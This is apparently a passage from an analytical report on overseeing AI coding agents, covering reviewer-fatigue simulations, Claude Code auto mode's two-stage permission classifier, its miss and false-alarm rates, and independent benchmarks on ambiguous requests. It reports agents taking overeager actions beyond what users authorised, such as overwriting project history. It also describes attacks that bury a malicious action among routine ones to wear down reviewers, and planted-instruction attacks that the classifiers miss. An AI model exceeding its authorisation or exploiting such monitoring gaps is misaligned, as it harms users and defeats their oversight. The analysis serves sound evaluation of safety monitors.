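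This estimate of s therefore applies to overseers who regularly see planted items, and s may fall once the developer stops planting them. The estimate also applies best to harms that resemble the planted ones. Anthropic largely avoided the first problem by showing each tester only one dangerous command. Evans and colleagues planted cases so slowly that no radiologist reported recognising one.

### A simulation of reviewer fatigue

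If reviewers have limited attention, asking them for fewer approvals might catch more harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored this in a computer simulation. A guard scored 125 actions an agent might take, most of them hard to judge, and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action it was sent until it reached a set number of reviews. After that, each further review lowered its chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

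| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when every action is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Under the same model, an attacker could get a malicious action approved by hiding it behind routine ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeds 40% of the time with 50 routine actions. If the guard sends 26% of them, the attack fails until there are about 100 routine actions.

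Turan says these results follow from the assumed decline in attention. Turan also chose the labels for the actions, and three simulated reviewers agreed with each other only moderately about them. The model assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, but Anthropic's testers caught far less. If people catch 17% of dangerous commands at the start of a session, preventing fatigue might keep them at that rate, but they would still miss the other 83%. Fewer prompts might also lead people to read each one more carefully, but the model doesn't include this effect and neither study tested it.

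### The two stages of Claude Code's classifier

Anthropic replaced most of the prompts. In auto mode, Claude Code always allows certain tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files, and it allows edits to files inside the project. A classifier checks the remaining actions, including shell commands and requests to websites.

The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 rules for what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, along with exceptions and guidance on what counts as the user's permission. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't use them to argue for approval. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier actions, because those may contain an attacker's instructions.

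In the first stage, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it would block it, a second stage considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions: false alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
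| 52 real "overeager" actions: miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

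Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on the base rate and on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If 0.1% of 100,000 actions were unacceptable, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 false alarms and let through about 10 more unacceptable actions. That would be worthwhile if a miss was less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, the limit would be about 77 times. A false alarm does little harm here, because the agent usually finds another way to continue or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals.

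According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by mid-November. People will therefore judge fewer single actions themselves. A developer who trained a new classifier on the verdicts of auto mode's classifier would get labels with a higher s but also copy its blind spots.

### What 52 examples can show

The classifier's 17% miss rate on 52 overeager actions corresponds to nine misses, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses out of 52, which suggests it is an average over several runs.

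Even zero misses would have left a lot of doubt about the true miss rate. If that rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses among n independent examples is (1 − m)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so the 95% upper limit for the miss rate after zero misses is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 52 examples, the limit is about 6%. Showing that a miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 examples without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

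The examples also have to be independent, unlike the replies from shared templates in Xiao's calibration set. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the success rate, but the attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, so the limit could be as high as 4%.

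These intervals account only for chance variation. The 52 actions were ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out harms that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same things as people, as it did in the tester study, its true miss rate is higher than 17%. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to choose what information the classifier receives, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new examples.

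Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the ones the classifier missed with Anthropic. After the changes, the classifier's miss rate across these attacks and a second set that Anthropic had not seen fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this is not an estimate of the miss rate on real traffic.

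### Tests on ambiguous requests

An independent test found a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the unacceptable ones. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode's classifier never checks. Among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier let through 70.3% of the unacceptable ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

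Ji and colleagues say that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks are so different. They deliberately made every request ambiguous, whereas Anthropic collected actions that someone in a real session had recognised as wrong. Ji and colleagues' false alarm rate is also about 80 times Anthropic's. A more lenient threshold would raise misses but lower false alarms, so the fact that both are much higher shows that their test items were much harder to tell apart.

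Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found out why in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit. Of the 143 actions that exceeded the agent's authorization, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

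The researchers then added the missing rule to each request and had each product's checker judge the same actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rule added | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell for all three products. Using a stronger model without adding the rule didn't help. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 acceptable actions in another test, up from 23. When the agents received the rules and repeated the tasks, none proposed an action that went too far.

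Verdicts on the original requests would be nearly useless as training labels. While the agents were working, the checkers for Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code blocked 46%, 7% and 20% of the actions that went too far, and 37%, 10% and 31% of the acceptable ones. The Codex and Qwen Code checkers therefore blocked acceptable actions at a higher rate than actions that went too far, although none of the differences was statistically significant. With the rules added, the checkers for every product blocked at least 74% of the actions that went too far and at most 3% of the acceptable ones.
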